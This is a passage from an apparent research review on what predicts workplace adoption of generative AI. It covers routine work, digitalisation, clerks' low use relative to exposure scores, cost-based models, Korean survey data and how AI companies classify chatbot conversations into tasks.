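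He then found no clear effect on either kind of change. A 10-point rise in AI use went with a fall of 2.5 points in the share of workers who had lost tasks to technology, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to +0.1. If AI had been removing many tasks, this share should have risen. It is therefore less likely that routine work appears to hold back adoption largely because AI has already made its users' work less routine, but the result doesn't rule this out. A clerk who used to type every reply and now edits drafts may find her work less monotonous without thinking that she has lost a task, since she still answers messages.

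AI could also make work more routine, which would hide any slowing effect that routine work has on adoption. Gathmann and colleagues found that routine tasks among German workers increased by about 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of exposure to AI, mostly within occupations. If generative AI similarly made its users' work more repetitive, some of them would move into the repetitive group and make adoption there look faster than it was.

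The German result probably carries over less directly. The increase was in monitoring, mainly among people who also worked with a computer, and it appeared among workers whose tasks were not often prescribed in every detail. Someone who watches a process for an hour and steps in when it goes wrong has a routine task by this definition, but might well answer no when an interviewer asks about repetitive tasks of less than ten minutes.

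Gathmann and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, checking whether industries with more routine work in 2006 gained more AI technology by 2018. Across 56 industries, more routine work went with larger gains, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for broad sector, since manufacturing gained more AI technology than services did. The remaining estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. To find out which came first for generative AI, researchers would need to ask the same people about their work before and after they started using it.

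## Do more digitalised workplaces adopt generative AI sooner?

Henseke's comparison of workers in the same occupation controlled for computer use, so it provides little evidence about whether computers themselves help generative AI to spread. In principle, they could help or hinder it. Suppose the online shop once kept its orders on paper and then bought an order system. Its clerks now work at a screen, can look up any order and have some practice in learning new software, so they can start using a chatbot more easily. But the system also emails tracking links to customers, so the clerks get fewer of the short, repetitive messages that a chatbot could have answered.

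"Earlier digitalisation" can mean digital infrastructure or automation pressure. Digital infrastructure is the computers, stored data and skills that a worker or firm can build on. Automation pressure is how far older software or machines have already taken over a worker's tasks. A policy analyst who writes reports on a computer all day has plenty of infrastructure and little automation pressure. A packer who never uses a computer and has lost half his tasks to a robot arm has little infrastructure and a lot of automation pressure. A payroll clerk probably has a lot of both.

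The argument that software has already taken the tasks concerns automation pressure, but nearly all the available evidence concerns infrastructure.

### Computer use in 35 countries

Henseke estimated how much AI use rises with an occupation's exposure to AI in each country in his study. In Norway, workers in occupations one standard deviation more exposed were about 16 percentage points more likely to use AI. In Romania and Portugal, the difference was only about 2 points, so even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used it.

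He then compared these slopes with each country's digital intensity, the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time. The correlation was 0.88, so digital intensity accounts for about 77% of the variation in slopes between countries (0.88² = 0.77).

Some of this is unsurprising, since a clerk who works on paper can't easily paste a letter into a chatbot, and the exposure score doesn't account for such differences between countries. But highly computerised countries may have other advantages too, and 35 countries are too few to separate the effects of many factors at once.

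Henseke therefore tested six other characteristics one at a time, using partial correlations. Each one correlates the slope with a characteristic after removing the part of both that digital intensity can predict. The intervals in the table are rough because they come from a standard approximation that gives every country equal weight.

| Country characteristic | Partial correlation with the slope | Rough 95% interval |
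|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who had training in the past year | 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Average amount of abstract work | 0.41 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Average organisational influence | 0.19 | −0.2 to 0.5 |
| GDP per worker | 0.04 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| Share of workers with tertiary education | −0.13 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Share of workers who are self-employed | −0.18 | −0.5 to 0.2 |

Training accounts for about a quarter of the variation that digital intensity leaves unexplained, and abstract work for about a sixth. The training result fits the idea that skills are part of the infrastructure, although the survey counted training of any kind, not just in AI. National wealth seems to matter little once computer use is taken into account. The average amount of routine work was not among the six characteristics, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether countries with more routine work use generative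 AI less at the same level of exposure.

Countries where more people work at computers have the steepest slopes. These countries have probably also automated more tasks, so they should have the flattest slopes if automation pressure outweighed the benefits of infrastructure across a whole workforce.

### AI and robots in Britain

In *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues used the Skills and Employment Survey 2024, which covered 4,893 British workers in late 2023 and the first half of 2024. Workers answered separate questions about software with artificial intelligence and about robots or other automated machines that carry out complex physical tasks. They also estimated how many employees at their workplace used computerised or automated equipment.

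AI use was more common in more digitalised workplaces, but robot use was not. The share of workers using AI also rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, while the share working with robots stayed at around 11%. A likely reason is that AI software runs on computers people already have, whereas robots need their own equipment and often changes to the building.

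However, workplaces where nearly everyone uses a computer are usually offices, and chatbots are better suited to office work. In finance and business services, 32% of workers used AI, compared with 17% in other industries. Robots were most common in manufacturing, at 29%. The link between digitalisation and AI may therefore partly reflect the kind of work people do. The survey also did not define "artificial intelligence", and people who use a lot of software are more likely to come across a product with that label.

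The question about equipment also mixes infrastructure with automation. An accountant with a laptop and a machine operator on an automated production line would both raise their workplace's score, but researchers couldn't tell from either answer whether the equipment had taken over any of their tasks.

Computers are now so common in British workplaces that using one can explain only some of the differences in AI use. By 2024, 78% of workers said computers were essential or very important in their job, up 33 percentage points from 1997. Most workers who did not use AI in their job therefore already relied on a computer.

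### Digital records in Danish firms

A Danish study measured infrastructure in a way that hardly involves automation. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked surveys of firms with at least five employees to government records on the firms and their staff. Firms reported how far they stored information digitally in six areas: human resources, finance, marketing, customer feedback, the supply chain and production. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 18. A firm that scans its invoices would get a higher score even if a clerk still typed every figure into the accounts.

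About half of the firms used generative AI in 2024. The table compares firms of similar size, industry, region and workforce. It shows how many percentage points more likely a firm was to use each technology if it stored more information digitally or considered cloud services important. Standard errors are in brackets. "Core AI" covers machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition.

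| | Generative AI | Core AI | Robots and other advanced technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital storage score one standard deviation higher | +8.7 (1.6) | +8.1 (1.2) | +5.8 (1.3) |
| Cloud services important to the firm | +12.1 (4.0) | +6.9 (3.2) | +4.0 (3.3) |

One standard deviation is a little under 5 points on the 18-point scale, so the differences are sizeable but not overwhelming. As in Britain, robots and similar equipment seem to depend less on digital infrastructure than AI does. The benefit may also vary between industries. In manufacturing, a higher storage score was associated with core AI adoption that was 11 points higher. In trade and transport, the difference was only about 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

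Most of the data on firms' characteristics date from 2022, before the surveys, but the storage score and the importance of cloud services come from the same surveys as the data on AI use. So a firm might have digitised its records because it wanted to use AI, and Pulito and colleagues point out that some cloud services now include AI features. Still, firms seem to regard infrastructure as a constraint. Their most common concerns about adopting AI were legal issues (45%) and insufficient infrastructure (40%), ahead of the cost of buying AI (29%).

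*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among large American companies. Public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, were larger and spent relatively more on research, sales and administration than those that hadn't. The researchers, who work for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, interpret this as a sign of earlier investment in organisational capabilities. But this spending measures digital infrastructure much less directly than the Danish score does, and the comparison group may include companies that use other firms' AI.

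### When the earlier technology came first

Brunetti, Dughera and Ricci (2025), in *Technological path-dependency in AI adoption*, avoided the Danish timing problem by following the same firms over several years. They recorded which technologies about 7,000 Italian firms with at least nine employees adopted between 2015 and 2017, and whether those firms invested in AI between 2019 and 2021. They also separated robots from information technology, which they defined as big data, augmented reality and networks of connected devices.

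Firms that had adopted either information technology or robots were 1.8 percentage points more likely to invest in AI than otherwise similar firms, a large difference given that only 1.3% of all firms did so. The researchers then matched adopters with non-adopters that resembled them in size, management, workforce and other recorded characteristics. In this smaller sample, the difference was 3.6 points for information technology and 3.4 for robots. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences, such as a manager's enthusiasm for new technology.

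Firms with robots were more likely to invest in AI. This result matters most here because robots take over tasks. If earlier automation generally left less for AI to do, these firms should have been less likely to invest in it.

The result may not carry over to office work, though. Robots mostly replace physical tasks, and these investments came before ChatGPT, so some of the AI may have helped run the robots. In industry, earlier use of robots raised the chance of investing in AI by 2.1 percentage points. In services, the estimate was 1.1 percentage points, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or negative.

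Brunetti and colleagues also conclude that information technology leads firms to train staff in AI, while robots do not. Their evidence for this contrast is weak because the two estimates in the matched sample were close, at 1.6 points for information technology and 1.3 for robots. The main difference was that the estimate for robots was less precise.

Remote work provides a cleaner test of infrastructure because when a clerk starts working from home, the employer has to provide a laptop, online access to records and better security, but the clerk's tasks stay much the same. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used American job advertisements to test whether firms that hired more remote workers during the pandemic later adopted more generative AI.

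Technology companies are keen on both remote work and generative AI, so a simple comparison of firms would be misleading. Schubert instead used differences in the pressure on firms to offer remote work, which depended partly on how many competitors for the same workers were likely to offer it. He estimated that a 10-point rise in the share of remote jobs a firm advertised in 2021 and 2022 increased the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 percentage points. When he compared occupations within the same firm, the increase was 0.7 points. The results were similar when he measured the pressure using long commutes, which make remote work more attractive to employees.

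Remote work also led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms that already sought such skills responded more strongly. Both findings suggest that firms could reuse what they had built or learned. But the response was also larger in firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that these firms found remote teams unproductive and turned to AI to compensate, which would be a different mechanism from reusing infrastructure.

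Job advertisements mainly reflect adoption led by employers. An employer may advertise for someone who can build AI tools while its existing clerks use none, or its clerks may all use a free chatbot that its advertisements don't mention.

### How a digitalised firm can hide low use among routinised workers

Even if digitalised firms adopt more AI overall, their most routinised workers may adopt less. The table shows three invented firms with 100 workers each. Two of them are digitalised, and in those two, older software has already replaced many routinised jobs, so more of the remaining workers do varied work.

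| | Digitalised firm A | Digitalised firm B | Less digitalised firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with varied jobs | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, AI users | 40 (50%) | 38 (48%) | 10 (25%) |
| Workers with routinised jobs | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, AI users | 1 (5%) | 3 (15%) | 6 (10%) |
| AI users among all workers | 41% | 41% | 16% |

Both digitalised firms, A and B, have far more AI users than the less digitalised firm. But routinised workers in firm A use AI half as often as those in the less digitalised firm, perhaps because software already does the tasks they would have used it for. Routinised workers in firm B use it more often than those in the less digitalised firm. A researcher who knows only the total for each firm can't see this difference between A and B.

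The mix of jobs explains much of the gap between firm A and the less digitalised firm. If firm A had 40 varied and 60 routinised jobs but kept its rate of AI use in each group, 23% of its workers would use AI. The mix therefore accounts for 18 of the 25 percentage points between the two firms, and different rates of use within each group account for the other 7.

Pulito and colleagues reduced this problem by holding constant the shares of graduates, managers and white-collar workers in each firm. But they had no measure of how routine the workers' jobs were, and white-collar workers include both payroll clerks and policy analysts.

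The same problem affects comparisons between countries. A steep slope in Norway could come mostly from programmers and other professionals, and so tell us little about clerks who do repetitive work. Henseke's results for education show that a pattern among individuals may not hold between countries. Within occupations, workers with tertiary education had a slope 2.7 points steeper than other workers in his joint model, but countries with more such workers did not have steeper slopes once he accounted for digital intensity.

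### Has anyone measured the automation of a worker's own tasks?

None of these studies measures how many of a worker's own tasks older software had taken over before generative AI arrived. Heavy computer use, digital records and remote hiring are forms of infrastructure. The Italian robot data measure earlier automation, but only for the whole firm, so an accountant in a car-parts factory would count as working in an automated firm even if the robots had never affected her job.

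The European survey behind Henseke's study came closest, because it asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks, and 24% said yes. Henseke used their answers to study the possible effects of AI, not to predict who would adopt it. They would be hard to use for prediction because the question covered any technology, including AI itself, and did not ask when the tasks disappeared. A clerk whose payroll program took over her calculations in 2010 would give the same answer as one who started using a chatbot to write her letters in 2024.

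Still, in Henseke's data, AI use was no lower where more people had lost tasks to technology. We might expect it to be lower if automation pressure strongly discouraged the use of AI. Across his groups of computer users, the share of workers who had lost tasks was about 2 percentage points higher where AI use was 10 points higher. After he accounted for general differences between occupations and between countries, the difference fell to 0.3 points (95% interval −1.4 to +2.1). However, AI itself may have removed some of the tasks, which could hide a negative effect of earlier automation on AI use.

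The evidence therefore counts against the broad claim that digitalised workplaces adopt generative AI more slowly because older technology already does the work. Any slowing effect of earlier automation has been too weak to cancel the advantages of computers, data and skills for the workforce as a whole. But the narrower claim, that a clerk has less use for a chatbot once software has taken over her routine tasks, remains untested. It could be true even in the firms and countries where generative AI is spreading fastest.

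## Do office clerks use generative AI as much as their tasks allow?

Office clerks spend much of the day on short text tasks, such as filling in forms, answering enquiries and checking documents. A chatbot could help with a lot of this work, so if repetition matters most, clerks should be among the heaviest users of generative AI. But clerks have also worked with computers for decades, and many follow procedures that somebody else wrote. If earlier automation or fixed procedures matter more, clerks should use AI less than other workers for whom it could do as much.

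In the United States, workers in several clerical jobs use generative AI far less than exposure scores predict. The evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, for which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about their use of AI task by task.

### Ten tasks for each worker

The online survey covers American adults aged 18 to 64. Bick and colleagues included questions about tasks in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. Together, these waves include 13,920 employed people with a known occupation.

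Workers typed in their job title, which the survey matched to an occupation. They then saw only the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for that occupation, since asking about thousands of possible tasks would be impractical. They ticked the ones they did themselves, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI then ticked the activities for which they used it regularly. Unlike AI companies' chat records, the survey includes people who don't use AI, so it can show what share of the people who do a task use AI for it.

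Occupations' rates of AI use in November 2025 had a correlation of about 0.8 with their rates in each of the other survey waves, so the answers seem fairly reliable. But the respondents belong to an online survey panel and may be more comfortable with technology than colleagues who would never join one. The researchers weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but weights can't correct for this difference.

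In about four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI for their job, but the rate exceeded 70% in only about one in six. Among tasks, the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

### How well do exposure scores predict use?

Bick and colleagues compared these rates with six exposure scores. Three come from *GPTs are GPTs* and differ in how much weight they give to software built on a language model.

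| Basis of the exposure score | Share of the variation in AI use between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| What a language model could speed up alone | 4.5% |
| The same, plus tasks that need extra software, at half weight | 40% |
| The same, with those tasks at full weight | 50% |
| Match between the abilities a job needs and those AI has demonstrated | 53% |
| Overlap between a job's tasks and patents | 23% |
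| The 2018 ratings of suitability for machine learning | 0.6% |

Bick and colleagues give the range as 5% to 53%, excluding the 2018 ratings. Those ratings gave some support to the argument from repetition, but they are almost no help in identifying which occupations now use generative AI. That is only weak evidence against the argument, because the ratings predate chatbots and barely differed between most occupations.

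Even the best exposure scores predict individual workers' AI use poorly. They explain about 9% of the variation in use between workers, while a worker's exact occupation explains about 18%. Many workers don't use AI even though others with the same job title do.

### Six clerical jobs below the line

Bick and colleagues looked for jobs that exposure scores predict badly. They fitted a straight line to predict each occupation's rate of AI use from its exposure, using the score that gives full weight to extra software. The predicted rate is roughly the rate in an average job with the same exposure. Six of the ten occupations furthest below their predicted rates were clerical.

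| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI | Predicted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% | −46.4 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% | −44.2 |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% | −33.6 |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% | −30.9 |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% | −29.4 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% | −26.6 |

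Among occupations with enough respondents to count, only animal caretakers had a lower rate of generative AI use than receptionists. Fast food workers (11.3%) and cleaners of offices and other buildings (13.8%) used it more, although a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as serving meals or mopping floors.

These six jobs probably make clerical work look worse than it is, because the published list includes only occupations with large gaps. Chance also plays a part. Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error can exceed 20 percentage points. But chance alone would be unlikely to put six jobs from the same field among the ten largest shortfalls.

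Individual tasks show a similar pattern. Only 7.9% of the workers who check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance used AI to do it, compared with a predicted 27.6%. The figures were 4.1% and 18.4% for operating office equipment, and 14.6% and 27.8% for preparing health or medical documents. None of the respondents who record service or repair work used AI for that, even though filling in records is very routine writing.

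### Which explanations did the survey test?

Bick and colleagues use a simple model to organise the possible explanations. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain in productivity exceeds her cost of adopting it:

gain from AI > barrier for the task + barrier for the worker + everything else

Some barriers to using generative AI affect everyone who does a task, such as a rule against putting patients' records into a chatbot, while others depend on the worker, such as a lack of confidence with new software. A gap between exposure and use could come from either kind of barrier, or from an exposure score that overstates the gain from using AI.

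They suggest several barriers for clerks. They also observe that workers in jobs above the line tend to have a lot of autonomy, which may make AI easier to adopt and give them more reason to increase their output. The survey tested very little of this.

| Suggested explanation | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Clerks have modest technology skills | No |
| Clerks have little incentive to use AI | No |
| Standardised workflows, compliance rules and confidential data get in the way | No |
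| Jobs with unexpectedly high use offer more autonomy | No |
| Experience with AI in one part of life leads to use in others | Yes, but not for clerks in particular |

The explanation based on confidential data fits medical secretaries well but some other jobs badly. Personal financial advisers handle clients' private affairs under strict regulation, and 80% of them use generative AI. So do 85% of information security analysts, whose job is to protect confidential data. Rules about data therefore can't be enough on their own to keep use low, though they may still matter more to a medical secretary, who handles patient records in nearly every task, than to an adviser, who can also use AI for market research.

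Clerks work at a computer all day, so modest technology skills are also a doubtful explanation, though skill with a booking system may not help much with a chatbot. The survey's data on AI use outside work could test this. If clerks lack the skills or the interest, they should also use AI less than other people at home, but if rules at work hold them back, they should use it there about as often as anyone else. Bick and colleagues don't report that comparison.

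The evidence that autonomy matters is a list of jobs in which more people used AI than predicted. It includes chief executives, research scientists and special education teachers, who have some freedom in how they work. But it also includes laundry workers (49% use AI, against a predicted 21%) and shuttle drivers (56% against 30%), who are less obvious examples. Operations research analysts, who use mathematics to advise organisations on decisions, fell far short of their predicted rate, which was the same as that of medical secretaries. Only 33% of the analysts used AI, although few people would say they lack autonomy. Henseke's European study, which did measure workers' control and influence, is better evidence that they matter.

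### Learning from one task to the next

Bick and colleagues did test learning as an explanation. Once somebody has worked out how to use a chatbot for one task, trying it on another takes less effort.

The first of three tests compared current users in the same occupation who did the same number of tasks. Those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, a difference of about 9%. Keen people tend to start early, so the difference could reflect enthusiasm rather than experience.

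The second test tried to avoid that problem. For each worker, the researchers measured how often *other* people used AI for the rest of that worker's tasks. People often use AI for data analysis, so somebody whose job includes it has more reason to learn AI than somebody whose job doesn't, regardless of how keen either of them is. Using only differences of this kind, the researchers estimated that a 10-point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using it for a given task by 5.4 to 7.0 points.

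The third test applied the same method to AI use outside work. Having a job whose tasks led people to use AI also made them more likely to use it at home.

If these estimates are right, learning could help explain why clerks use AI so little. Suppose a clerk and an analyst write the same letters to customers. The analyst uses AI for half of her other tasks, while the clerk uses it for a tenth of hers. That 40-point difference would make the analyst 22 to 28 percentage points more likely to use AI for the letters. The clerk would be less likely to use it because none of her other work gives her a good reason to start.

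The estimates assume that people inclined to use AI don't choose jobs with tasks that suit it. To make this assumption more plausible, Bick and colleagues compared workers within broad fields, such as office and administrative work. When they compared people in the same detailed occupation, the 10-point effect fell to 1.3 points. People with the same job title do nearly the same tasks, so this smaller estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence for or against the effect. The survey therefore reasonably supports learning across tasks but can't show how much of the clerical gap such learning explains.

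The survey shows that habits differ greatly between individuals. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether somebody uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, and allowing each person a separate tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Much therefore depends on differences between individual workers or their workplaces, most of which age and education don't explain.

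### When a clerk costs less than AI

Exposure scores take no account of what using AI would cost, or how good a bargain the worker already is. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, built a model that includes both. In their model, AI gets the task when

AI's productivity ÷ cost of using AI > worker's productivity ÷ worker's pay

Because of what economists call comparative advantage, AI may not be worth using for every task, even if it is faster than a worker at all of them.

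The table applies the rule to a clerk who writes standard letters and an analyst who writes market summaries. An exposure score would rate the two tasks the same. The cost of using AI includes the software and the time spent checking and correcting its work. All the numbers are invented.

| | Clerk's letters | Analyst's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's output per hour | 20 | 0.5 |
| Worker's pay per hour | $20 | $50 |
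| Worker's output per dollar | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cost of each item with AI | $0.80 | $40 |
| AI's output per dollar | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| Cost with AI if someone must first remove confidential details | $1.20 | $50 |
| AI's output per dollar in that case | 0.83 | 0.02 |

A small extra cost matters more when a task is cheap to begin with. When there are no confidential details to remove, AI costs less than either worker. Removing them adds 40 cents to each letter and $10 to each summary. AI then costs more than the clerk for a letter, but still much less than the analyst for a summary.

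The clerk's skill matters too. If years of practice let her write 30 letters an hour for the same pay, she produces 1.5 letters per dollar, more than AI does even when no details need removing. In this model, repetition can slow adoption because it makes the clerk faster without necessarily raising her pay. The same thing may have happened in the American customer-support study, where AI did not speed up agents with more than a year in the job.

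Lindenlaub and colleagues applied the model to the German survey that separated worker-led from employer-led use. They estimated workers' productivity relative to pay, converted exposure scores into a measure of AI's productivity, and inferred the cost of using AI for each task from whether people used it. The resulting index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, while exposure alone accounts for 14%. The two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

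The comparison somewhat favors the new index because its costs come from data on adoption, which contain information about the outcome that an exposure score lacks. If people rarely use AI to check documents, the model assigns that task a high cost. That cost could reflect a privacy rule, clumsy software or a suspicious manager, and the model can't distinguish between them. Exposure alone also did much better in the American data, where the best scores explained about half of the variation. The German survey asked about a much wider range of AI, including robots, which may be one reason for the difference.

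The rule also describes an employer's decision better than a worker's. An employer that pays $1 for a letter cares whether AI can produce one for 80 cents. A clerk on an hourly wage earns the same either way, and when deciding whether to use a free chatbot, she is more likely to think about effort, boredom and the risk of getting into trouble. Most AI users in the German survey had started using their main tool on their own initiative, so a cost comparison may predict their behaviour without being the reason for it.

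### Office workers in Korea

Office workers seem much keener in South Korea. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers that the country's central bank ran in May and June 2025. Of those workers, 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some point and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Use was concentrated in professional, managerial and office jobs, and much lower in service, sales and manual jobs. As in America, use rose with exposure.

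This is evidence against the idea that office work in general holds back the adoption of generative AI, but it is weaker evidence about routine clerks. The survey divides workers into nine major occupational groups, and one group of office workers can include both a data-entry clerk and someone who plans budgets. Suppose 70 of 100 office workers do varied work and 60% of them use AI, while the other 30 do routine clerical work and 20% of them use it. Then 48% of the whole group use AI, which could easily place office workers among the heavier users even though few routine clerks use it.

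Suh and Oh describe the high-use occupations as ones traditionally seen as "cognitive" and "non-routine". American economists have usually treated clerical work as the standard example of routine office work. A reader who accepted both descriptions could count Korean office workers as evidence that non-routine workers adopt AI quickly and American clerks as evidence that routine workers adopt it slowly, even though some of them do the same job.

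The Korean figures also count workers who have used AI but don't use it regularly. According to The Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*, more than 30% of workers had used AI even in the occupations where use was lowest, but only 17.1% of all workers used it regularly for work.

Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does adopting AI raise productivity?"), put the reduction in working time from AI at 2.8% for professionals, 1.9% for office workers, 1.5% for managers and 0.6% for service workers. These averages probably include people who don't use AI, since users as a whole saved 3.8%, more than any of these groups. If so, the averages reflect both how many people in each group use AI and how much time each user saves.

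Office workers turned less of the time they saved into extra output than professionals did. For each percentage point of working time saved, professionals' output rose by about 0.7 points more than office workers' output. Suh and colleagues suggest that this is because professionals have more autonomy and more visible results. This is plausible, but neither this study nor the American survey measured autonomy, so neither can test whether it explains the difference between occupations.

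The Korean results cast some doubt on the idea that clerks make little use of generative AI because employers would fill any time saved with more work. Across all Korean users, time saved had almost no correlation with extra output (0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gains as leisure on the job. Clerks who can keep the time they save have a good reason to use a chatbot, but this depends on the job, and a customer-service agent with a queue of callers probably can't keep it.

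Workers seem to have started much of this use themselves. Suh and colleagues compare the 51.8% of workers who had used generative AI with the 9.6% of firms that reported using AI in a 2024 survey. They expect larger gains from what they call standardised tasks, such as accounting and routine reports, once employers redesign the work so that AI does most of it and people handle the exceptions. This is a forecast about adoption led by employers, which the survey of workers does not test.

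### Low use or an inflated prediction?

A clerical job can fall below the American line because clerks use AI unusually little or because the exposure score sets the line too high for them. Comparing clerks with the average worker avoids the exposure score. In November 2025, about 41% of all workers in the same survey used generative AI for their job. All six clerical jobs had lower rates over the four waves, so the exposure score does not explain the whole gap.

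For some of the six occupations, though, most of the gap comes from a high prediction. Insurance claims clerks were 27 points below their prediction but only about 6 points below the average worker, because the score predicted that they would use AI far more than most people do. Receptionists, by contrast, were 46 points below their prediction and about 33 points below the average worker, so their use is low by either measure.

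There are good reasons to distrust that prediction. Medical secretaries, customer service representatives, claims clerks and operations research analysts all have a predicted rate of exactly 61.0%, presumably because all their tasks count as exposed, which gives them the highest possible score. The score gives full weight to extra software, so a task counts even if it needs a program that the employer hasn't bought or that nobody has built. For example, an AI booking system might save a receptionist hours a week, but she can't install one herself.

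The score may also miss what makes the work awkward to do with a chatbot. A receptionist mostly gives information and arranges appointments, which look like easy tasks for a chatbot, but she does them while the phone rings and a visitor stands at the desk, and speaking is quicker than typing a prompt. Suh and Oh found that AI increased the time workers spent on a few tasks, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or handling customers' complaints. Clerical jobs can include a good deal of such work.

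An exposure score also doesn't show how much of a task older software already does. Earlier automation, which Bick and colleagues did not measure, may therefore partly explain why the prediction for clerks looks too high.

A different exposure score might predict lower AI use among clerks. Pulito and colleagues found in Danish data that exposure measures based on AI's results in benchmark tests predicted actual use better than measures based on patents or focused on language models. Bick and colleagues measured the clerical gap only with a score focused on language models, although the score based on abilities fitted their data slightly better. They also used the original GPT-4 ratings, but cite a replication in which newer models given the same instructions produced notably different scores.

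The strongest sign that exposure isn't the whole problem comes from comparing tasks with occupations. If AI use depended only on how well AI suits a task, the task would predict use at least as well as the worker's occupation. In the American data, occupation explains 11.1% of the variation in use and the task explains 10.7%, but this difference is tiny and covers all workers, not just clerks. A more informative test would be whether clerks use AI less often than other office staff for tasks they share, such as preparing documents. If they do, an inflated exposure score can't be the reason, because the task is the same.

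## Which tasks do records of AI use show being handed over?

Surveys depend on workers noticing and remembering that they used AI, but AI companies also keep records of what people ask their models to do. In these records, people bring routine tasks to chatbots less often than varied ones, but are more likely to want the chatbot to do the whole task when it is routine. Office tasks also seem to make up a larger share of the work when firms build AI into their own software, which their employees may never see. These findings all depend on how the companies classify conversations by task.

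### How a conversation becomes a task

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses an AI model to match each anonymised conversation to the O*NET task that fits it best. If a user pastes in a customer's complaint and asks for a polite reply, the model might match the conversation to a task about answering customers' letters, which O*NET lists for certain clerks. Counting these matches gives each task's share of all conversations.

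Bick and colleagues point out that AI companies count use in different ways. OpenAI classifies each message a user sends, with the previous ten messages as context. Anthropic classifies whole conversations. Microsoft does the same for Copilot, but can split one conversation between several activities.

Counting messages rather than conversations can greatly change the totals. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages. A typical session that produced one in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers, contained a single request. Counting messages would give the chat 13 times as much weight as the session, while counting conversations would weight them equally.

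### Routine tasks in conversations with Claude

Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, used Anthropic's public data on four million conversations to study which kinds of task people bring to Claude. They used another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 3,514 O*NET task descriptions from 1 to 10 on 35 items. Five of the items make up a routineness score, and the rest measure six other characteristics, such as creativity and complexity.

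They then calculated rank correlations, which show how closely the order of tasks on one measure matches their order on another. Use of Claude had a correlation of −0.131 with how often people repeat the task in the same way, and −0.135 with how predictable its results are. The highest correlation, 0.173, was with the need to generate ideas. So people bring repetitive tasks to Claude less often, but the relationship is weak, since a task's rank for repetition accounts for less than 2% of the variation in its rank for use (0.131² = 0.017).

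A clustering algorithm, which puts tasks with similar scores together, sorted the tasks into three groups.

| Group | Routineness score | Creativity score | Share of tasks | Estimated share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic problem solving | 3.4 | 6.4 | 60% | 70% |
| Procedural and analytical work | 5.8 | 3.4 | 29% | 25% |
| Standardised operational tasks | 7.1 | 1.5 | 11% | 5% |

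The last column corrects an apparent misprint. Agarwal and colleagues report that each task accounts for an average of 3.31% of conversations in the first group and 2.45% in the second. But 2,100 tasks at 3.31% each would add up to nearly 7,000%. Dividing both figures by 100 makes them fit the overall average of 0.028% per task.

On these estimates, standardised tasks get about half as many conversations as they would if conversations were spread evenly across tasks. Procedural tasks, which are also fairly routine, get nearly their full share. The standardised tasks also had by far the lowest scores for mental effort and specialised knowledge, so their simplicity may explain their low use as much as their repetitiveness does.

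The top 5% of tasks, about 176, accounted for 59% of all conversations. The first group has the highest average mainly because it contains more of these very popular tasks, so its average doesn't show that people use Claude a lot for complex work in general.

The analysis also leaves out the more than four-fifths of O*NET tasks that nobody was recorded bringing to Claude. Some must be routine office tasks, and including those might make the relationship more negative. But others are varied physical tasks, which would have the opposite effect.

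### What does the routineness score measure?

The five items in the routineness score are:

- how often people repeat the task in the same way
- how far they have to follow set procedures
- how predictable the results are
- how much supervision the task needs
- how susceptible the task is to automation

The last item is a problem for studying whether routine work speeds up automation, because it builds part of the answer into the routineness score. Raising this one rating from 1 to 10 would add 1.8 points to a task's score, about one standard deviation.

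It isn't clear which way this biases the results. If Gemini gave high ratings to tasks that a chatbot does well, the item would make routine tasks look more popular than they are. If it gave high ratings to tasks that older software does well, such as calculating tax, the item would make routine tasks look less popular. However, the correlation with repetition alone, which excludes this item, is also negative, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the circular part of the score.

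The other items combine repetitive work with prescribed work, although the two are separate influences in the arguments about adoption. Gemini also had only a short description of each task. That was probably enough to identify data entry as repetitive, but not to determine whether a particular clerk does it for ten minutes or eight hours a day.

### Conversations are not workers

A task can have many conversations without having many users. Bick and colleagues express the number of conversations about a task as a product:

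conversations = amount of the task in the economy × share done with AI × conversations needed each time

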